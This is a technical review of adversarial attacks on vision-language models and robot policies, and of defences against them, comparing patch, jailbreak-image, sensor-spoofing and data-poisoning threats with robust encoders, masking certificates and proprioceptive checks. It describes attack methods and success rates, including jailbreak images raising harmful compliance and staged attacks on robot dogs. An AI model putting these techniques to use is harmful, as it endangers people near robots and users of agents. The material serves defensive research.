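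The experiments used a digital patch at a fixed position in the camera image, so the persistence result hasn't yet been shown for printed patches or real arms. On the long tasks, the robot recovered 70.7% of the time if the patch disappeared after 0.4 seconds, about twice as often as when it disappeared after two seconds. Even a defence that detects every patch could therefore act too late to save the task.

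## Which attackers are realistic?

On present evidence, the most realistic attackers are people who submit altered images to online agents and people who interfere with satellite positioning. A passer-by with a printed patch is a less realistic attacker, because the best-known attacks on traffic signs mostly fail on commercial cars and cruder methods often achieve the same effect. There is no known public report of a malicious attack on a robot controlled by a language model.

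| Attacker | Access needed | Knowledge assumed in published tests | Plausible goal | Evidence on deployed systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passer-by who can alter a scene | A spot in the camera's view | Often the model's weights, sometimes only its answers or a similar public model | Stop a robot or make it obey a false order | Mixed: 2 of 30 test combinations hid a sign from commercial cars; only demonstrations on robots with language models |
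| Someone near the sensor with equipment | Line of sight or radio range | How the sensor works, rarely the software behind it | Hide an obstacle, or block or falsify a position | Strong for satellite positioning, with many recorded incidents; research tests only for LiDAR |
| Supplier of model files | A file that developers build into a product | The base model's weights, but not the buyer's later training | Hidden influence over many products | Malware in model files, but no known case of a backdoored encoder |
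| User who submits images | An ordinary account, or a web page the agent reads | Public encoders, but not the target model | A false answer, a bad purchase or a breach of content rules | Strong in tests on commercial assistants; spammers have used crafted images against filters |

Attackers in published tests often know more than real ones would. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 29 attacks on visual perception. Of these, 20 assume white-box access, including 8 of the 14 that work through physical objects or light. This assumption is unrealistic for commercial cars, because a passer-by can't inspect their software. It is more reasonable for a robot that runs an open policy such as OpenVLA.

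The supplier row also includes people who supply training data. Li and colleagues' survey of robot models warns that developers train on demonstrations from many sources that may not have been vetted. The widely used Open X-Embodiment collection combines about a million demonstrations from 21 institutions. Some developers also train robots on synthetic data from a *world model*, which predicts how a scene will change. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that one poisoned world model could produce many poisoned training examples, and so affect robots whose developers never encountered the original attack. The paper infers this from attacks on image generators and doesn't demonstrate it on a robot.

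### Why not just knock the sign over?

Sceptics have argued for years that most attackers have no use for adversarial examples. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) reviewed papers on defences. Most of these papers assumed an attacker who is given an image and may change it only slightly. The researchers looked for a real product that someone could attack only by making an undetectable change, and found no compelling example.

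Gilmer and colleagues' best-known example is the stop sign. An attacker who wants cars to miss it can put a bag over it or knock it down. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light, from any angle and against any model. Wind also blows signs over, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. They therefore doubted the value of a classifier that resists subtle changes but reads ordinary signs less well.

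Similarly, anyone who wants to stop the warehouse robot can cover its camera or leave a box in the aisle. An adversarial patch takes more work, and a worker may notice it and take it down.

Ordinary hacking can be simpler too. *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, August 2026) describes two separate ways to take full control of a humanoid robot, one of which starts over Bluetooth. According to *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026), the Bluetooth attack needed no password and gave access to the computer that controls the robot's movement, cameras and speakers. The manufacturer has released firmware that reportedly blocks this attack.

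The same article describes a new public database of flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Attackers could exploit 897 of the 1,134 assessed flaws over a network or from nearby, and only 8 required touching the hardware. Of 255 flaws specific to robots, attackers could exploit 167 over a network without logging in. Attackers therefore have easier options, but these counts don't measure how common misperception attacks are, because such databases rarely list a model's tendency to misread a pattern.

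The objection is most convincing when the attacker wants disruption. A covered camera produces an obviously blank image, and a sensibly designed robot will stop. But an attacker who wants the robot to drive at a worker needs it to perceive an empty aisle, and covering the lens won't achieve that.

A false perception doesn't always require an optimised pattern. Gilmer and colleagues point out that people wear shirts printed with road signs, which a car may mistake for real ones. An optimised pattern is worth the effort mainly when the machine has to see something different from what people nearby see. In the attacks on commercial assistants, for example, a buyer sees a toy watch while the shopping agent sees a premium one.

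Gilmer and colleagues also cite real attacks on machine perception, by spammers who design images to get past filters and by people who crop or re-film pay-per-view broadcasts so that copyright software won't recognise them. These attackers make large, obvious changes because nobody they care about will object. Gilmer and colleagues criticised research that limited attackers to tiny changes, so their criticism mostly doesn't apply to the printed signs and patches in later robot studies.

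### Thirty attacks on four commercial cars

Sceptics also expect high success rates in the laboratory to fall on real products. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, using four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling brands in the United States. They chose three published attacks, including the 2018 sticker attack on stop signs. All three hide a sign from a car's sign reader and had already transferred between research models.

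The researchers built each attack on two public models and tried it on every stop sign or speed limit function the cars had, running each of the 30 combinations three times. The cars read every sign correctly when there was no attack. Two of the combinations hid the sign in all three runs, and the other 28 had no effect in any run. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

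Reported transfer rates were a poor guide to which attacks worked. The attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, failed in all ten of its combinations, while the 2018 stickers, with a reported rate of 18.9%, worked in one. Both successes were against the stop sign function of the same car, and no attack worked on that car's speed limit function.

Three failures in a row are weak evidence about a single combination, since an attack that works half the time would produce them one time in eight. But 84 failures across 28 combinations leave little doubt that these attacks rarely transfer to these cars.

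Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is part of the explanation. Three of the cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had driven past its position. The researchers showed them a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove on, and the cars still registered it. An attack that hides a sign from such a car must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an attack that creates a false sign needs to succeed only once.

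A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the car has *n* separate chances to read the sign, and the attack fools it each time with probability *p*, independently of the other times. Then

P(sign stays hidden) = pⁿ

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With five chances and a success probability of p = 0.5 on each, the attacker hides a real sign 3% of the time but creates a false one 97% of the time. A study that averages over single frames would report 50% for both. When Wang and colleagues rescored earlier hiding attacks to account for memory, some success rates fell from 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

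Memory probably doesn't explain most of the attacks' failures on the road, however. The one car that didn't remember signs resisted all the attacks, and the only car that was fooled did remember them. A simpler explanation is that the attacks didn't transfer to the cars' unknown detectors.

The test also has limits that favour the sceptics. It covered only hiding attacks, although memory makes it easier to fake a sign than to hide one. The cars drove at 5 mph, which gave their cameras more time to read each sign than at normal speed. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign readers sold in the United States in 2023, but this figure counts all sales of five brands, and they tested one model from each of four brands.

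### One image, many copies

A low average success rate across products is only limited reassurance, because an attacker can choose a vulnerable product. On one car, two different attacks hid the stop sign every time, and other cars of that type presumably run the same software. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already reported consistent success against one commercial car's sign reader in real driving conditions, without access to the sign reader's model.

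Copies of a model also share its mistakes. An altered image on a popular web page can reach every agent that opens the page, whereas a knocked-over sign affects only one junction. If those agents run the same model, the attack doesn't have to transfer between models. In their survey of embodied AI, Li and colleagues argue that weaknesses in a shared encoder also spread to all the different products built on it. That claim is too broad, since jailbreak images have failed to transfer even between models with the same encoder, but it fits the results for attacks that cause misperception better.

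Scale benefits attackers who work with digital images most, because a printed patch has to be put up at every site, where differences in lighting and viewing angle may stop it from working. Ordinary hacking also scales. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a flaw, since fixed, that let an attacker use a certificate taken from one robot vacuum to command others in the same cloud region. The researcher who found it demonstrated this only on two vacuums he owned, but saw signs of the same command feature in about 674,000 devices.

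The other common reply to the sceptics is that agents now act without a person watching. Gilmer and colleagues considered an attacker who hides a command to a voice assistant in innocent-sounding audio, and noted that the disguise matters only if someone is listening who might become suspicious. The same is true of a browser agent that shops alone or a robot on a night shift.

When no one is watching an agent, an attack is more likely to go uncorrected, but it also doesn't need to be subtle. A sheet of paper with a plain written order may be enough. Lack of supervision therefore makes attacks more plausible in general, but it doesn't make sophisticated ones more likely. None of the attack studies compares supervised agents with unsupervised ones, so the size of the effect is unknown.

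### What has happened outside research

Interference with satellite positioning is the best-documented attack on a machine's perception. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* reports that the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization recorded 36,253 interference events between January 2023 and September 2024. A separate group estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in a single month. The monthly figure can be higher because it counts flights rather than events.

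Incidents continued through November 2026. On 9 November, dozens of aircraft near Amsterdam's Schiphol airport lost their GPS signal for about 20 minutes, according to *Dozens of planes lose GPS near Schiphol in jamming attack* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The jamming signal probably came from the North Sea, where a Russian arms convoy was sailing. Later that month, *140 fly ramt af jamming* ("140 aircraft hit by jamming"; Martinsen, 2026) reported that interference between Denmark and Britain, centred on a Russian warship, had affected 140 aircraft. The two reports may describe the same episode.

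It is often unclear who is responsible for an attack. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) reports that a Danish naval officer mostly blamed Russia for jamming over Stockholm, while an analyst traced it to a ship in the Baltic that had switched off its tracker. Katola also describes a Finnair flight that had to climb again when interference disrupted its approach to Kuopio in Finland, but changed runway and approach direction and landed on time.

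These cases show that capable attackers exist and use their equipment near civilians. They are weaker evidence about misperception, because most of the November reports describe jamming, which blocks a signal rather than falsifying it. A receiver can report that it has lost its signal. Airliners also have pilots and other instruments, which a small drone or delivery robot may lack.

The public record on robots controlled by language models consists of demonstrations and disclosed flaws. *當Physical AI走進現實* (iThome, 2026) describes a stage demonstration in Taiwan by VicOne, a car and robot security company. VicOne's researchers had trained a robot dog to make a heart gesture at a picture of a smiling woman and a fighting gesture at a picture of a boxer. When they laid a flyer with prominent words about combat over the woman's picture, the dog raised its fist. The demonstration shows that the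 attack is possible, but it is weak evidence about other robots because VicOne trained the model, chose the gestures and has products to sell.

Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* ("A hack? No, they just talked, and a Unitree robot dog attacked a person"), reports another staged attack, at the Black Hat security conference in the United States. Speech alone made the robot attack, by injecting an instruction rather than creating a false perception.

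The lack of real cases is only modestly reassuring. Few such robots work among the public, so attackers have had few targets. An attack might also pass for an ordinary fault. If a robot hits someone because it wrongly perceived an aisle as empty, the evidence looks much the same whether an attacker or bad lighting caused the error. To tell the difference, investigators would need the camera images and a reason to suspect an attack.

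### Do small errors grow?

A weak attacker would matter more if a robot turned small errors into large ones. Ma and colleagues argue that many failures of embodied AI come from mismatches between a system's layers rather than from a flaw in the language model or the hardware. In a typical robot, one layer chooses a goal *g*, a second plans a path τ and a third sends commands *u* to the motors. Each solves its own problem:

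g\* maximises U(g | x)

τ\* minimises J_plan(τ | g\*, ŝ)

u\* minimises J_ctrl(u | τ\*, ŝ)

Here *x* is the instruction and its context, ŝ is the robot's estimate of the state of the world, *U* measures how well a goal fits the instruction, and the two *J* functions are costs. Each of the three solutions can be the best available by its own standard and the combination can still be unsafe, because ŝ may differ from the real state and because each layer passes on only part of its information. For example, a planner may route the robot around an area because people work there, but the controller receives only the path, so it can't distinguish a harmless deviation from a dangerous one.

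The claim that errors grow needs a condition. Suppose the robot's error at step *t* is eₜ, each pass through the loop multiplies it by *k*, and a new perception error *d* is added every time:

eₜ₊₁ = k·eₜ + d

If *d* is 1 centimetre and *k* is 0.8, the error never exceeds 5 centimetres. If *k* is 1.2, the error reaches almost 1.9 metres after 20 steps. Whether feedback corrects or magnifies errors therefore depends on the robot's design and the situation.

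Cars that remember signs are a good test of the argument because they combine two layers that each work sensibly alone. The detector reads signs, and the memory keeps them until the car has passed. Connecting the two magnifies one kind of error and removes another. If an attacker makes the detector report a false sign for one second, the memory can preserve the error for a minute or more, as Ma and colleagues would predict. But if the attacker hides a real sign, a single correct reading outweighs all the later misses because the memory keeps it.

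The kind of error matters as well as its size, since Wu and colleagues' simulated robot recovered far more often from random errors than from equally large errors caused by a patch.

In the sign example, the mismatch explains how long the error lasts, but the error begins in the detector, and a better detector would have prevented it. Wang and colleagues measured only which sign the car displayed, so their test can't show an error growing into a dangerous movement. In their survey of world models, Liu and colleagues also write that small errors build up between prediction and action, but four of their five main points closely resemble those of Ma and colleagues. Neither survey measures how often this happens.

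The same trade-off would apply to the warehouse robot. If it remembered each worker for several seconds, hiding a worker from it would be harder, but every brief false detection would stop the robot for longer.

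## Can the encoder be made robust?

Training can make an encoder much harder to fool, but none of the encoders described here withstands every attack, and most handle ordinary pictures somewhat worse than the original encoders do. In one test, small changes to the pixels cut a model's accuracy on questions about pictures from 71.5% to zero, while a model with a specially trained encoder got 41% right. In simulated patch attacks on robots, the best defense reduced failures from 100% to 28.6%. Masking parts of the picture can prove that a small patch did not greatly change a robot's action, but it takes many more calculations for each decision.

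### Training against the worst case

In *adversarial training*, the training program searches for the most damaging small change to each picture and then trains the model on the altered version. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes this as the standard defence against altered images. The goal is

min_θ mean [ max_δ loss( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ], where ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is a training picture, y is the correct answer and f_θ is the model with weights θ. The loss is a number that grows as the model's output gets further from y, and the mean is over all training pictures. The change to the picture is δ, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single colour value, which must stay within the budget ε. The attacker looks for the change that raises the loss most (the inner max), and the defender chooses weights that keep that loss low (the outer min).

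Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with a few gradient steps per picture. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) write in *Double Visual Defense* that this often adds five to ten times the computation of ordinary training. Because the search is approximate, the trained model has no guarantee of robustness. Researchers have to test it with attacks, and a weak attack will make it look more robust than it is.

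### Why one encoder can protect many models

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, applied this idea to the encoder alone. Their method, FARE, needs no correct answers. It compares the new encoder, E, with the original one, E₀:

loss(x) = max_δ ‖E(x + δ) − E₀(x)‖², where ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Training lowers this loss, so the new encoder gives an attacked picture nearly the same vectors as the original encoder gives the clean one. The projector and language core receive only these vectors from the picture, so if the vectors barely change, their input is almost the same as it would have been without the attack, regardless of the question or the attacker's goal.

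The new encoder's vectors also match those of the original CLIP, so a developer can put it into a model built on CLIP without retraining anything else. An earlier method, TeCoA, lacked this advantage because it trained CLIP to classify attacked pictures into a fixed list of categories, which distorted its vectors for everything else.

The protection extends only to models that use the same original encoder. Robot policies built on SigLIP would need a robust SigLIP. Some models, such as the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, have no separate encoder to replace.

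### What the 2024 encoders gained and lost

FARE took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues tested it in LLaVA-1.5-7B, with pixel changes of up to 4/255. They tried to make the model output one of six exact sentences, such as false advice to sell stocks, using 25 pictures for each. The attacks always worked with the original encoder and never worked with FARE. The test was fair because they built each attack against the encoder being tested.

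An attacker who only needs a wrong answer does much better. On VQAv2, a standard set of questions about pictures, LLaVA with FARE got 68.3% right without an attack and 30.5% with one. The warehouse robot's case lies somewhere between the two tests, because the attacker needs the robot to make one particular error, seeing the aisle as empty, but doesn't need it to produce an exact sentence.

The new encoder was also less accurate at classifying clean pictures, averaging 61.1% across 13 unfamiliar collections, down from 73.1%. With it, LLaVA was more often wrong about which objects were in a picture. A version trained against smaller changes classified 67.0% of clean pictures correctly but only 20.5% under attack, compared with 32.4% for the version trained against larger changes.

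Robust encoders also help against jailbreak images. Without an attack, LLaVA with its original encoder complied with 12 of 40 harmful requests. With a jailbreak image, it complied with 24 using the original encoder and 15 using FARE. When the attack could change the image four times as much, it complied with 36 and 23, respectively. The researchers call these results preliminary and warn that better attacks may do more damage. A robust encoder can also remove only the image's contribution, so it doesn't address the 12 requests that LLaVA complied with without an attack.

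Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks*, report similar gains for their encoder, Sim-CLIP+. One type of jailbreak image succeeded against two LLaVA models 34.0% and 28.0% of the time with the original encoder, and 19.3% and 15.0% with Sim-CLIP+. Scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed. However, they built those images on another model, MiniGPT-4, so the attack was not adaptive. They also suggest that their training works partly by obscuring the gradients that attackers follow, so an attacker who searches differently could still find a weakness.

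### Training on attacked pictures from the start

The early robust encoders were made by briefly training existing encoders further on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) argues that this training differs too much from CLIP's original training on pictures and captions, so the encoder loses abilities and its robustness transfers poorly to other data.

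Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by using attacked pictures from the beginning. Their encoder, ΔCLIP, went through about 5.8 billion training samples, which took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. They then built a second model in which they also trained the language core on attacked pictures. The table shows LLaVA's accuracy on VQAv2 with each encoder:

| Encoder in LLaVA | No attack | Changes up to 4/255 | Changes up to 8/255 |
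|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 61.8% | 31.3% | 22.4% |
| FARE | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
| ΔCLIP, with the core also trained on attacked pictures | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

Under attack, ΔCLIP was roughly twice as accurate as the older robust encoders. It also beat the original CLIP on clean images, but it is a larger encoder and takes higher-resolution images. It scored 0.7 points lower than a version of CLIP that takes images of the same resolution.

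The paper's claim of "little-to-no cost" holds for that test but not for every dataset. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, accuracy without an attack fell from 61.4% to 37.8%. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, it fell from 77.5% to 46.1%. Some of the drop may come from the different training data, since Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI's private data gives the original CLIP an advantage on ImageNet-A.

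Training the core as well gained 11 points under the stronger attack but lost 5 points on clean pictures. This worked only with a robust encoder. When Wang and colleagues tried the same training on a model with the original CLIP, the model broke down completely. They give few details of that attempt, but the result fits the argument that the core can't learn to correct an encoder whose output an attacker can change at will.

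A low attack success rate can also be misleading, because a model that makes little use of an image is hard to attack through the image. Wang and colleagues tried to make models output exact sentences by altering images by up to 16/255. The attack worked 65.0% of the time against FARE and 26.7% against TeCoA. They suspect that TeCoA's rate was lower because the model relied less on the image. Its captions under weaker attacks were much less accurate than FARE's.

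Later work has mostly confirmed the value of scale. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) examined encoders that other researchers had trained adversarially. The largest, trained on a web-scale set of pictures and captions, kept much of CLIP's ability to classify unfamiliar pictures, while medium-sized ones trained only on ImageNet-scale data were much harder to connect to a language model. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) still tests its encoder in LLaVA, an old family of models. Results from small, old models are weak evidence of how much a robust encoder would help a current commercial model.

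An encoder that resists attacks may still handle natural variation poorly. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested vision-language models on difficult natural images and found that robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases. Switching to a robust encoder could therefore make a warehouse robot less safe overall, since it faces glare and odd angles every day and may never be attacked.

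### Training a robot's encoder against patches

The training described so far assumes that every pixel changes a little, but a patch completely changes one area, so defending against it needs different training. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, fine-tuned the encoder of the robot policy OpenVLA on pictures with patches. One part of the loss keeps the vectors for a patched picture close to the original encoder's vectors for the clean picture. A second part does the same for clean pictures, to preserve normal performance. They kept generating new patches during training so that the encoder would not adapt to just one.

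Across the four groups of tasks in the LIBERO simulator, the paper's own patch made the original policy fail every time. Fine-tuning reduced that failure rate to 65.8%, while failures without a patch rose only from 25.3% to 26.8%. The fine-tuned policy also performed almost as well with random patches as with none, so the training removed most of the disruption that a meaningless pattern causes. The protection was weakest on long tasks, where the policy still failed 91.2% of the time under attack.

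In the main results, the researchers don't say whether they rebuilt their patch against the repaired encoder. This matters because the policy failed 96.6% of the time when Zhang, Yin and colleagues later attacked the same defence with a newer kind of patch in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026).

### Keeping attention off the patch

Zhang and colleagues traced the failures to *attention*, the mechanism that sets how much each step of a model's calculation draws on each part of the picture. The steps that produce a movement normally draw on the gripper and the object, but when a patch was in view they drew mostly on the patch.

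Their defence, SARF, also changes only the encoder. A frozen copy of the original policy (the teacher) processes clean pictures, while the encoder being trained (the student) processes disturbed ones. Training pushes the student to produce vectors similar to the teacher's, preserve the relations between the parts of the picture that matter for the task, and give the movement steps the same pattern of attention as the teacher does. The last requirement contributed most to the defence. Without it, failures on one group of tasks rose from 17.0% to 87.5%.

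Averaged over all four groups, SARF reduced OpenVLA's failure rate under attack from 100% to 28.6%. Without an attack, the repaired policy failed 23.5% of the time, almost the same as before the repair. Zhang and colleagues made the attack adaptive by rebuilding the patch against the repaired policy, but they used the same attack method and left adaptive attacks by other researchers to future work.

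SARF also helped a real robot arm. Across three tasks with 100 trials each, a printed patch cut the average success rate from 72.0% to 23.0%. SARF raised it to 65.0%, compared with 40.7% for the older fine-tuning. All three policies faced the same printed patch, so SARF was tested against an adaptive attack only in simulation. The study gives no success rate for SARF on the real arm without a patch.

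### Suppressing the patch inside the model

*Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that operates while the policy is running and doesn't change its weights. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's internal vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature became active whenever a patch was in view. When a simple classifier detects a patch, the defence subtracts part of that feature from the internal vectors.

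The classifier detected patches well, catching 82% to 85% of the moments with a patch and raising false alarms less than 1% of the time. The repair worked much less well, raising success under attack from 26.0% to 32.4% in the best of four tests. With 500 runs per condition, that gain is only slightly larger than chance would explain, and the gains in the other three tests were under 3 points. The success rate of SmolVLA, one of the two policies, also fell by about 5 points when there was no attack.

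The test was mild, because the patch appeared only 3 or 10 times in each run, and Horiba and colleagues leave unfamiliar attacks to future work. The patch probably affects much more of the model than this one feature, so detecting a patch is more useful for stopping the robot than for recovering what the camera would have shown without it.

### Finding the patch and painting over it

Another approach is to clean the picture before the policy uses it. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looks for areas that hold the policy's attention for a long time. The gripper does this too, so the system discounts any attention that the arm's known position explains. It then tries several edits on each suspicious area, such as greying it out or filling it in from its surroundings. An edit qualifies if it draws attention away from the area and a different kind of edit has a similar effect on the rest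 of the picture. The system stores successful edits and rechecks them as the robot moves.

With one of the 2024 patches in view, OpenVLA never completed a task in simulation. The RECLAIM defence raised its success rate to 52.9%, compared with 68.8% for the undefended policy without an attack. Results were similar for two other kinds of patch, but the success rate was 38.3% for a fourth. On NORA, a different policy, the defence raised the success rate only from 37.1% to 40.1%.

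Without an attack, the defence lowered average success by only 1.3 points, but success on long tasks fell from 50% to 30%. A plain grey square in the scene did not harm the undefended policy. With the defence running, success with the grey square fell from 67.9% to 59.2%, so the cleaning itself can reduce success when an unfamiliar but harmless object is in view.

Timing is a bigger problem for anything that moves near people. RECLAIM took 0.55 seconds per decision on average, about twice as long as the undefended policy. Most decisions took the normal time, but every 20 steps a full search took almost six seconds. The warehouse robot could not safely keep moving during that search. Zhu and colleagues also generated all their patches in advance and report none designed to evade the defence.

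The table compares the four defences in simulation. The patches and the starting performance differ, so small differences between rows mean little:

| Defence | Success under attack, undefended | Success under attack, defended | Success without attack, undefended | Success without attack, defended | Patch rebuilt against the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder fine-tuning (Xu and colleagues) | 0% | 34.2% | 74.7% | 73.3% | Not stated |
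| Stabilised attention (Zhang and colleagues) | 0% | 71.4% | 76.8% | 76.5% | Yes |
| Feature suppression, best case (Horiba and colleagues) | 26.0% | 32.4% | 54.4% | 54.6% | None reported |
| Patch removal (Zhu and colleagues) | 0% | 52.9% | 68.8% | 67.5% | None reported |

### Proof by masking

All these results cover only attacks that someone has tried. A *certified* defence comes with a proof that no attack of a specified kind can succeed, including ones that nobody has invented yet. For patch attacks, the proof relies on covering parts of the image.

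Suppose a picture may contain a patch anywhere, but the patch is no larger than a known size. The defender prepares a set of masks so that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it is. The classifier labels the picture once with each mask in place. At least one of those labels comes from a picture with the patch fully covered, although the defender doesn't know which one. If all the labels agree, they match that one, so no patch within the size limit could have changed the answer.

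Under attack, the labels will often disagree, because the patch is still visible in most of the masked pictures. The defender can then add every possible second mask to each masked picture and run the classifier again. The defence accepts a masked picture's first label only if no second mask changes it.

A false label caused by the patch will fail this check as long as the classifier can still recognise the scene with any two masks applied, because one of the second masks covers the patch and the label switches back to the true one. The true label passes when the first mask covers the patch, because the picture then has no visible patch wherever the second mask is placed.

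The number of checks grows quickly with the number of masks. With 36 masks, there are 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs to check, in addition to the 36 single masks. With 64 masks, there are 2,016 pairs. OpenVLA took about 0.27 seconds per decision in Zhu and colleagues' tests, so 630 checks in a row would take nearly three minutes. Running them in parallel would save time but not computation.

Using fewer masks means making each one larger or accepting a smaller maximum patch size. Masks that are M pixels wide and start s pixels apart are certain to cover a patch only if it is at most M − s + 1 pixels wide. For example, 75-pixel masks starting 38 pixels apart cover patches up to 38 pixels wide. Larger masks hide more of the scene, which makes the policy's outputs less reliable.

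### What CertVLA certifies

A robot's movements are continuous numbers, so two masked pictures almost never produce exactly the same action. Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, replace "the same" with "close enough". Let Aᵢ be the action with mask i in place, and Aᵢⱼ the action with masks i and j. The robot may carry out Aᵢ as a certified action if, for every second mask j,

d(Aᵢⱼ, Aᵢ) ≤ τ · Qᵢⱼ

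where d measures the difference between two actions. Qᵢⱼ is a measure of how much that pair of masks normally changes the action when there is no attack, and τ is a tolerance that the researchers set using further unattacked runs. CertVLA stops at the first mask that passes, so with 36 masks it needs at least 36 calculations for a decision but often fewer than the full set. If no mask passes, the robot still acts, but the run loses its certificate.

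A certified action is close to one the policy would have chosen with the patch covered up. This holds for any pattern on the patch, including one designed by an attacker who knows the defence. It also holds for a whole run if every decision in the run is certified. The guarantee applies only if the patch is a single connected area that fits within the size limit in every camera view. A patch can exceed that limit as the robot approaches, because it takes up more of the image.

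With CertVLA, four policies completed between 83.5% and 94.0% of their tasks under simulated patch attacks. The share of runs that were both successful and fully certified ranged from 61.8% to 94.0%. The defence also worked against adversarial textures on objects, because the proof doesn't depend on what the pattern looks like. One policy, OpenVLA, needed extra training to work with masked pictures.

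The evidence from a real robot is limited. In ten trials per condition, π0.5 succeeded nine times without a patch, four times with a patch, and six times with a patch and the defence. Chance could easily explain the difference between four and six. Only three runs were both successful and certified.

The certificate covers consistency rather than safety. Lu and colleagues' proof that a certified run completes its task also assumes that actions close to the masked predictions are good enough to succeed. The warehouse robot shows how this assumption can fail without an attacker. Suppose a distant worker is small enough to fit under one mask. With that mask in place, the aisle looks empty whichever second mask is added, so "drive" passes the check. "Stop" fails because one of the second masks hides the worker. The rule can't distinguish a patch from a person who appears that small, so it could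 certify driving at someone.

### Attacks that a robust encoder doesn't cover

These defences protect only against the changes they were designed for. Adversarial training covers pixel changes only up to a set size, and the strongest recent attack on commercial models used changes of up to 16/255, twice the largest in the accuracy table above. Masking protects against one small patch, but not against a larger patch, several separate patches or faint noise across the whole picture. Someone could also have tampered with a downloaded robust encoder.

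Sensor spoofing is out of reach for any encoder, because the sensor's output is already false when the encoder receives it.

Written orders remain a problem for a robust encoder because it represents them correctly. Hossain and Imteaj tested Sim-CLIP+ against attacks that combine written text with harmful pictures. These attacks succeeded 82% to 96% of the time with the original encoder and 64% to 74% of the time with the robust one. When Wang and colleagues attacked their most robust models with large changes to the pictures, parts of the target sentence began to appear as visible writing. Robust training had made meaningless noise less effective, and the search for a working attack had moved towards words that the model could read.

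## Can checks outside the model catch a false perception?

A check outside the model can catch a false perception if it uses evidence that the attacker hasn't falsified. In simulation, comparing the camera image with a robot's own joint readings restored most of the performance lost to adversarial patches. Checking a robot's written plan worked little better than guessing when the image was false, because the plan came from the same image. A simple controller that limits speed and force needs no image, but it only makes errors less harmful and doesn't correct them.

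### What counts as independent evidence?

Let A be the event that an attack deceives the robot's model, and B the event that a check misses the attack. The attack gets through only if both happen:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

Suppose the attack deceives the model 80% of the time. If the check uses separate evidence and misses 5% of false perceptions, 4% of attacks get through. If the check reads the same corrupted vectors as the model, it will usually fail when the model does, so nearly 80% of attacks get through, however well the check catches ordinary mistakes.

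The evidence also has to be about whatever the model misperceived. The warehouse robot's wheel sensors are independent of its camera, but they can't show whether a worker is in the aisle.

Good task performance can't replace a separate check for false perception. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) cites studies in which robot policies met their safety goals in normal tests but violated them when an attacker falsified their observations, even when their task performance did not drop.

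### Comparing the picture with the robot's joints

A robot arm measures its joint positions with internal sensors, which a printed patch can't affect. Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, used these readings to check the camera. From the joint positions and the arm's known dimensions, their method calculates where the wrist and gripper should appear in the image. It then looks for the parts of the image whose encoder vectors resemble the robot more than the background. The mismatch is

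D = √( Σₖ πₖ dₖ² )

where πₖ is the share of the total resemblance found in image part k, and dₖ is the distance from that part to the nearest place where the robot should be. If D exceeds a threshold, the method finds the parts that contribute most to the mismatch and makes the encoder ignore them, one after another, until D falls or it reaches a fixed limit.

The table shows how often OpenVLA completed its tasks in simulation under three patch attacks, with 100 runs per condition:

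| Group of tasks | No patch, no check | Patch, no check | Patch, with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial arrangement | 78% | 0% | 64–68% |
| Varied objects | 73% | 0% | 67–73% |
| Varied goals | 68% | 0–1% | 68–70% |
| Long tasks | 53% | 0–7% | 42–46% |

The check raised the success rate from 0–7% to 42–73%, which is close to normal for this policy. Results for four other patches were similar. Without an attack, the check changed the success rate by at most three percentage points. On a real robot arm, OpenVLA put a toy duck in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials without a patch and 5 of 20 with one. In a further set of trials, the check detected the patch in all 20 attacked trials, and the arm completed the task in 16 of them.

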